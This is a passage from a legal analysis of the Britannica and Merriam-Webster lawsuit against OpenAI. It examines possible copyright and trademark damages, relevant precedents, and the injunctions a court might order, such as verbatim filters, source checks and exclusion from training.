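But OpenAI bought more than a right to copy in those deals, which can also cover access to new articles, links, help with products and credits for using OpenAI's technology. If Judge Stein finds that training is fair use, OpenAI would owe nothing for it, and an expert would have to work out how much of a price like $16 million was for retrieval and display. OpenAI could add that it paid some publishers more to avoid a lawsuit, although the publishers could reply that legal uncertainty often lowered the price.

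Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers over pirated books is another possible comparison. Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) put the settlement at $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. At that rate, 100,000 articles would be worth $300 million, and 14 registered works would be worth $42,000.

The Anthropic settlement is a weak comparison for Britannica. Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries, whereas Britannica put its articles online itself. The settlement also covered only books whose owners had registered them before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication, so the people it paid could have claimed statutory damages. Britannica's online articles probably would not have met that condition.

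The publishers may also have to show that they sued in time. Copyright claims must be brought within three years, and the publishers sued on 13 March 2026, one day before the third anniversary of GPT-4's release. OpenAI had trained the model before then. But courts in New York count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it, and the Supreme Court held in *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024) that a plaintiff whose claim is on time can recover damages for infringements more than three years old.

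### Lost visits and profits from copying

The publishers could also claim the income they lost because ChatGPT answered questions that would otherwise have brought readers to their sites. Suppose britannica.com lost 100 million sessions a year to copied answers, a tenth of the one billion it reported for 2024, and that every thousand sessions earn $20 in advertising. The loss would be $2 million a year, before any lost subscriptions. On these assumptions, lost advertising alone may be worth much less than a licence. The publishers would have to exclude visits they lost because ChatGPT supplied uncopyrightable facts.

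OpenAI's profits are potentially larger and harder to connect to Britannica. The publisher only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then prove its expenses and show which profits came from sources other than the copyrighted work. But that revenue must be reasonably connected to the infringement. In *Davis*, the designer offered the sales of his opponent's parent company, which were nearly $1.7 billion. They included clothes from brands that had nothing to do with the advertisement, and the appeals court said this was not enough.

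OpenAI's total revenue would probably be too broad in the same way, since people pay for ChatGPT to write code and draft letters as well as to look things up. The publishers would need a narrower figure, such as revenue from subscribers who mainly used it to search reference sites. OpenAI also lost billions of dollars in 2025. A company can profit from one product while losing money overall, but OpenAI would have many costs to deduct.

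OpenAI's valuation reflects investors' expectations about the company, not its profits from copying an encyclopedia, so the publishers' allegation about it has more rhetorical than legal value. Fortune reported their allegation that OpenAI had built a "$730 billion company on the back of" their work, while Courthouse News put the company's value at $840 billion, including $110 billion of new investment. In the Perplexity complaint, the publishers call that company's $20 billion valuation "indicative of the potentially massive illegal transfer of revenue".

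### Money for false credits

The main provision for count five is 15 U.S.C. § 1117(a). It lets a plaintiff who proves false designation of origin recover its own losses, the defendant's profits and the costs of the lawsuit, "subject to the principles of equity", which gives judges considerable discretion. A judge can award up to three times the proven loss and, in exceptional cases, attorneys' fees.

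The general request for statutory damages makes sense for the copyright counts, but such damages look unavailable on this count. Section 1117 provides them only for counterfeit marks and cybersquatting (registering a domain name in bad faith to profit from someone else's mark), and Reed Smith describes count five against OpenAI as resting on false designation and dilution alone. The publishers also requested statutory damages in their trademark count against Perplexity, where they alleged neither counterfeiting nor cybersquatting.

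The publishers might try to add a counterfeiting claim, arguing that an invented article labelled "Britannica" is counterfeit in the same way as a fake handbag labelled "Chanel". The law defines a counterfeit as a spurious mark that is identical or nearly identical to a registered one. The publishers would first have to plead infringement of their registered marks, which they have not done. OpenAI would reply that it used the real name to refer to the real company, even if the attribution was wrong. If the claim succeeded for both "Britannica" and "Merriam-Webster" and for one type of service, the award would be between $2,000 and $400,000, or up to $4 million if the counterfeiting was wilful. As with copyright, the award would not increase with the number of answers.

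Without a counterfeiting claim, the publishers need to prove how much money they lost because of false credits. The federal appeals court in New York held in *George Basch v. Blue Coral* (1992) that a plaintiff seeking damages must show either that customers were actually confused or that the defendant deliberately deceived them, in which case a court can presume confusion. A survey showing likely confusion might be enough for an injunction without proving the amount of the loss. Useful evidence would include proof that a school cancelled its subscription after reading a false Britannica entry in ChatGPT, or records of the cost of staff time spent answering complaints about errors Britannica never made.

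Courts sometimes award a plaintiff the cost of advertising to correct a false impression. In *Big O Tire v. Goodyear* (1977), a small tyre company won such an award after Goodyear's huge campaign for its "Bigfoot" tyre swamped the smaller company's name. The federal appeals court in Colorado set the award at a quarter of what Goodyear had spent on advertising in the relevant states. ChatGPT's false credits appear in private conversations rather than an advertising campaign, so there is no similar spending figure to start from.

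OpenAI's profits from false credits may also be small. Suppose ChatGPT brought in $10 billion of revenue in a year and one answer in every 100,000 falsely credited the publishers. Those answers' proportionate share of the revenue would be $100,000, before costs. This assumes that an answer with an invented quotation brings in as much as any other, but a user who noticed the invention might well cancel.

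Under *Romag v. Fossil* (2020), a court can award profits for false designation without proof of wilfulness. Fossil had sold handbags with counterfeit Romag fasteners, and a jury found that it had shown "callous disregard" for Romag's rights but had not acted wilfully. The trial judge refused to award profits for that reason. The Supreme Court held that the statute imposes no such requirement, though it called the defendant's mental state "a highly important consideration". OpenAI's published warnings about wrong citations would therefore matter here too, as evidence both that it knew of the problem and that it was not trying to deceive anyone.

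For dilution, however, Congress did make wilfulness a condition of recovering money. For blurring, the defendant must have wilfully intended to trade on the famous mark's recognition, and for tarnishment, to harm the mark's reputation. Otherwise the publishers can get only an injunction.

Tarnishment fits the publishers' complaint about errors better than blurring does, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would want people to think badly of Britannica. It is easier to believe that OpenAI intended to benefit from a trusted name. The publishers allege that OpenAI knows about the false credits, but knowing about a mistake is not the same as intending to profit from it or cause harm with it. To show intent, they would probably need internal documents, such as a message in which an employee argued for displaying Britannica's logo, even on text the model wrote, because users trust it.

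### Which company's profits count

The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025) that a plaintiff can collect profits only from the companies it has sued. Dewberry Group, a property business, had infringed an engineering firm's name, but it reported losses while affiliated companies with the same owner made tens of millions of dollars. The lower courts totaled the affiliates' profits and awarded nearly $43 million. The Supreme Court threw out the award because the statute refers to the "defendant's profits", and the affiliates were not defendants.

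OpenAI is a group of companies whose names and roles have changed. Ziff Davis named seven of them in its 2025 complaint, including OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Holdings. Florida's attorney general sued five in June 2026, including OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc. Piracy Monitor lists the defendants in Britannica's case as OpenAI, Inc. and its "business units". The publishers need to make sure the defendants include whichever company receives the money from ChatGPT subscriptions. If that company is missing, they can ask to add it when the stay ends.

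*Dewberry* was a trademark case, but the Copyright Act also refers to the profits "of the infringer", so Judge Stein would probably apply the same reasoning to counts one to four. Microsoft takes a share of OpenAI's revenue, but Piracy Monitor does not list it as a defendant, so the publishers would not be able to recover its gains unless they sued it too.

Under § 1117(a), a judge who finds an award based on profits inadequate can substitute a "just" sum. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a judge could base that sum on a company's real financial gain rather than the profits in its books. The publishers might rely on this provision if one OpenAI company ran ChatGPT while another recorded the income. It would help them much less if the whole group had made a loss.

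## The court order the publishers ask for

Damages would compensate the publishers for past copying and false credits, but they need an injunction to change what ChatGPT does in the future. Ticong described the request as a permanent injunction "to stop the alleged conduct". According to Angelo, the publishers want OpenAI to stop using their material. Angelo's description is broader because it includes uses that copyright law allows, such as ChatGPT taking the year of the Hamilton–Burr duel from a Britannica article.

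In their suit against Perplexity, Britannica (2025) and Merriam-Webster asked for an order against "the unlawful conduct alleged herein". They probably used similar words against OpenAI, because the two complaints share much of their structure.

A court can grant a permanent injunction only after a plaintiff has won. The publishers could seek a preliminary injunction before then, because the stay order, as published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, allows both sides to ask for "any other appropriate relief".

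### Destroying the models

Neither press account mentions a request to destroy OpenAI's models or datasets, and the publishers did not make one against Perplexity. The New York Times did make one against OpenAI and Microsoft, and its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), a proposed revision dated 25 June, ends by asking for the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". Britannica could still ask for destruction later, because federal judges can grant a winning plaintiff relief that the complaint did not request.

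The Times relies on 17 U.S.C. § 503(b), which allows a court to order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. Congress had things like printing plates and film negatives in mind. Before applying the provision to a language model, a judge would have to decide whether the model is a copy of the text it was trained on, or a tool for making copies.

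In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart and reached different conclusions about whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce, and granted an injunction. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Britannica's allegation that GPT-4 memorised its articles would matter a good deal to this question.

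Section 503(b) also leaves the decision to the judge, who could find destruction disproportionate. If Britannica's nearly 100,000 articles average 1,000 words, they total about 100 million words. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Britannica's articles would make up well under 0.1% of a training run that size.

The Supreme Court was cautious about a similar remedy in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001). It held that The Times and other publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases, but added that an injunction did not have to follow and that the parties might agree on payment instead.

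A destruction order in Britannica's case might also miss some of the models, because Britannica did not sue Microsoft. The New York Times, which did, alleges that Microsoft has copies of OpenAI's latest models or preferential access to them.

Deleting stored files is more realistic than destroying models. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books, it agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, but not any model. The US Federal Trade Commission went further in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. That was a settlement under consumer-protection law, so it is weak authority for a copyright judge.

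### What the publishers must prove

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute over fixed-price online sales, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an injunction should normally follow a finding of infringement. A plaintiff must prove four things:

- It has suffered irreparable injury.
- Money and other legal remedies are inadequate to compensate for that injury.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order.
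- An order would not harm the public interest.

The federal appeals court in New York applied this test to copyright in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010). A Swedish writer had published a novel about an elderly Holden Caulfield, the hero of J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The trial judge blocked the novel in the United States, presuming that infringement caused irreparable harm. The appeals court agreed that Salinger would probably win but sent the case back because he had to prove that harm.

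Britannica's attempt to sell OpenAI a licence makes the second requirement harder to meet. OpenAI can argue that money would be enough for a company willing to license its articles. In *eBay*, though, the Supreme Court refused to treat a willingness to license as decisive. The publishers can also repeat Britannica's objection, in their Perplexity complaint, to an infringer dictating licence terms "to its victims". If Judge Stein awarded damages without an injunction, OpenAI could in effect keep copying and pay later.

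The publishers might do better by showing that their losses are hard to measure. In *WPIX v. ivi* (2012), the New York appeals court upheld an order against a service that streamed television programmes without permission. The broadcasters' losses were hard to calculate, and ivi probably could not have paid them. Britannica can make the first argument about readers who never visit its website, but OpenAI is much better able to pay than ivi was.

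The last two requirements depend heavily on what the publishers ask for. A judge is unlikely to order ChatGPT shut down over one publisher's articles, because that would affect hundreds of millions of people. A filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing whole Britannica articles would burden OpenAI and its users very little.

### The advantage of the trademark count

Trademark plaintiffs can establish irreparable harm more easily. Under a 2020 amendment to 15 U.S.C. § 1116, the court presumes that harm once the plaintiff proves a violation, and the defendant must produce evidence to rebut the presumption. This applies to both parts of count five, false designation of origin and dilution.

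The Times will not have this advantage against OpenAI because, according to its proposed complaint, it voluntarily dismissed its trademark dilution count on 25 June 2026. Its remaining claims concern copyright and the removal of copyright information.

A California judge, Eumi Lee, has ruled on both kinds of request in AI cases. In March 2025 she refused a preliminary order that would have stopped Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics, partly because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. That November she temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" for a feature of its video app Sora, at the request of Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos. OpenAI could choose another name for its own feature, but it cannot choose another name for Britannica when citing it.

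OpenAI could also rebut the presumption. In *Nichino America v. Valent USA* (2022), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a judge's refusal to issue an injunction against a pesticide's name because the buyers were careful professionals. ChatGPT's users are much more varied, so OpenAI would probably rely instead on evidence that false credits are rare.

The publishers' delay could also weaken their request, especially for a preliminary injunction. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), the federal appeals court in New York thought a wait of about ten weeks undercut a bank's claim of urgency. The publishers sued 16 months after their licensing talk with OpenAI and then agreed to the stay. They could explain that they were following the judge's plan for the other cases, but it would still be awkward to argue that the harm is urgent.

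The presumption makes an order easier to get under count five, but that order would be narrower. Judge Stein could regulate how ChatGPT uses the names "Britannica" and "Merriam-Webster", but count five would not let him stop it from copying an article without a name attached.

### From "unlawful conduct" to specific terms

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. A judge therefore could not simply order OpenAI to stop "the unlawful conduct alleged herein". OpenAI could be fined for contempt if it disobeyed an injunction, so it needs to know what to change.

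Vagueness also hurt the music publishers in their case against Anthropic. They asked Judge Lee to protect a changing catalogue of possibly hundreds of thousands of songs, and she thought Anthropic could not tell which works the order would cover. Britannica could avoid much of that problem by listing its articles and web addresses and updating the list on fixed dates.

The table lists five possible orders. No court has considered them for Britannica, so the entries are estimates, and each assumes that the publishers have won the count in the second column.

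| Order to OpenAI | Supporting count | Technical feasibility | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fetch pages from the publishers' websites | One, retrieval | Easy for the websites, harder for copies elsewhere | No answers based on the current page |
| Block long verbatim passages | Two | Good; OpenAI already filters books and news | Fewer long quotations |
| Do not credit the publishers without checking the source | Five, invented text | Good for exact quotations, less certain for paraphrases | Slower answers and some lost credits |
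| Label incomplete excerpts | Five, omissions | Easy for a fetched page, hard from memory | An extra line of text |
| Leave the publishers' text out of future training | One, training | Easy for the websites, harder for copies elsewhere | Probably small |

### Fetching and filtering

OpenAI could stop fetching pages from britannica.com and merriam-webster.com by putting both sites on a blocklist. The publishers can already ask for this through robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore that file, whereas a court could enforce an injunction.

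A complete ban might go too far, though. If Judge Stein held that fetching is unlawful only when ChatGPT repeats Britannica's expression, the ban would also block lawful uses, such as looking up a date. It could also make false credits more common, because a user who asked where Britannica says the duel took place would get an answer from the model's memory, with no page to check it against.

Filters on verbatim text are easier to defend. OpenAI could hardly call them impossible, because it already runs one for books and news, according to Bloomberg Law. OpenAI might argue that the existing filter makes an order unnecessary, but without an order it could change the filter at any time.

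The difficult part is choosing how many consecutive matching words should trigger the filter. One sense in Merriam-Webster's definition of "plagiarize" is only 14 words long, so a filter that looked for runs of 30 words would miss it. Lowering the minimum to eight would catch ordinary phrases. For the dictionary, OpenAI would do better to compare answers with complete entries, using a file that Merriam-Webster supplied.

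The file would also have to leave out old editions whose copyright has expired, such as the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, from 1910 and 1911, which anyone in the United States may copy. A filter for identical wording would also miss close paraphrases, which can infringe too.

In January 2025, Anthropic agreed with the music publishers to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate failures that the publishers reported. Judge Lee approved the agreement. Britannica could ask for the same arrangement, with a deadline for OpenAI to reply to reported failures.

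### Checked sources and labelled excerpts

Reed Smith advises AI companies not to display branded attributions unless retrieval confirms that the output matches the cited source. A court could order the same restriction. Software can easily check an exact quotation by searching the page for the words, but a paraphrase is harder to check. A second model would have to assess whether "Burr felt insulted" fairly reflects Britannica's account of the quarrel, and that model could also be wrong.

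This order would conflict with a ban on fetching. If OpenAI had to check Britannica's page before crediting it but could not open the page, it could not credit Britannica at all. The publishers would have to choose between the two, or allow OpenAI to open pages only for checking.

Excerpt labels raise a smaller version of the same problem. When ChatGPT has fetched an article, OpenAI's software can compare the answer with it and add a label such as "three paragraphs omitted". If the model reproduces the article from its training, the software has nothing to compare the answer with. An order could require ChatGPT to label any such text as possibly incomplete, which would be accurate but not very informative.

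### Future training

Judge Stein could issue an order about training only if he first rejected OpenAI's defence that training is fair use. OpenAI could then remove the publishers' web pages from its training data before it trained the next model. It would have more trouble removing Britannica passages that other people had copied onto blogs or into shared datasets, although software that detects duplicate text could find many of them.

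Removing the text from an existing model, which researchers call "unlearning", is much harder. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in 2024 and found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose when the method also tried to preserve their other abilities. After compression, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Newer methods may do better, but a judge would want evidence of that before ordering OpenAI to use them.

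Users would probably lose little from a ban on future training, since other books and websites also explain the duel. They might notice the loss of Merriam-Webster's definitions and word histories more, because those have fewer close substitutes.

### Keeping correct credit

OpenAI could object that an order about the publishers' names would also discourage correct citations, because the simplest way to avoid false credits is to stop naming Britannica. Readers would then lose useful pointers to the source, and Britannica would lose the few visits they bring.

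The publishers can reply that they need an order only against false or incomplete attributions. Trademark law limits them to that, since it does not let them forbid accurate references. But an order not to make false attributions is close to an order to obey the statute, and OpenAI cannot know in advance every sentence its models will write. An order to run a particular check on particular kinds of answers is much easier to follow and enforce.

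Even a good check would block some correct credits. Suppose ChatGPT names Britannica in a million answers and 1% of the credits are false. A check that blocks 90% of the false credits and 5% of the correct ones would block 9,000 false credits and 49,500 correct ones. OpenAI could reduce the second number by having ChatGPT link to Britannica as further reading whenever the check fails, without claiming that the article supports the answer.

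The 1,000 false credits that got through would not necessarily put OpenAI in contempt. Under *King v. Allied Vision* (1995), a later ruling in Stephen King's dispute over *The Lawnmower Man*, a court in New York can find civil contempt only if the order was clear, the proof of disobedience is clear and convincing, and the defendant did not make a reasonably diligent effort to comply. A company that ran the required check and corrected the errors people reported would have a good defence.

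### Which products an order would reach

Britannica's reported examples include text from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so an injunction about GPT-4 alone would be nearly useless.

Judge Stein has already limited which models the other cases cover. In December 2025 he put Ziff Davis's claims on hold for nine models or versions, including o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, reasoning that adding them would require more documents and witnesses and delay the main copyright issues. He was managing discovery and did not rule out an injunction that covers newer models.

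The decision still creates a problem of proof for Britannica. An injunction prevents future harm, so the publishers need evidence that OpenAI's current products copy their articles or credit them falsely. The MDL may produce little such evidence, because most of the evidence there concerns older models. When the stay ends, the publishers should ask for logs from the models ChatGPT is using then.

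Getty's London case against Stability AI shows the risk. Getty won part of its trademark claim because the image generator had put imitation Getty watermarks on synthetic pictures, a fairly close visual equivalent of a false credit to Britannica. But the judge found infringement only for some early versions of the generator and called the findings "extremely limited in scope".

OpenAI could argue that the problem ended when it retired the old models. But in US courts, a defendant who voluntarily stops the conduct has to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume. That would be difficult to show if OpenAI used the same training data or citation software for later models.

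The publishers can avoid some of these problems by asking for an order that covers ChatGPT as a service, whatever model runs it. A blocklist or a source check works outside the model, so OpenAI could keep it through each upgrade. Such an order is harder to apply to OpenAI's products for businesses and developers. OpenAI could filter the text it sends to a developer's homework app, but the developer might then shorten a Britannica excerpt and remove the label. Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds the defendants, their agents, and people who receive notice of it and act in concert with them, so the developer would not violate the order merely by being OpenAI's customer.

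Settlements can deal with old models more directly. When Warner Music settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno agreed to introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Britannica could ask for a similar promise in exchange for a licence, even if Judge Stein would not order OpenAI to withdraw a model.
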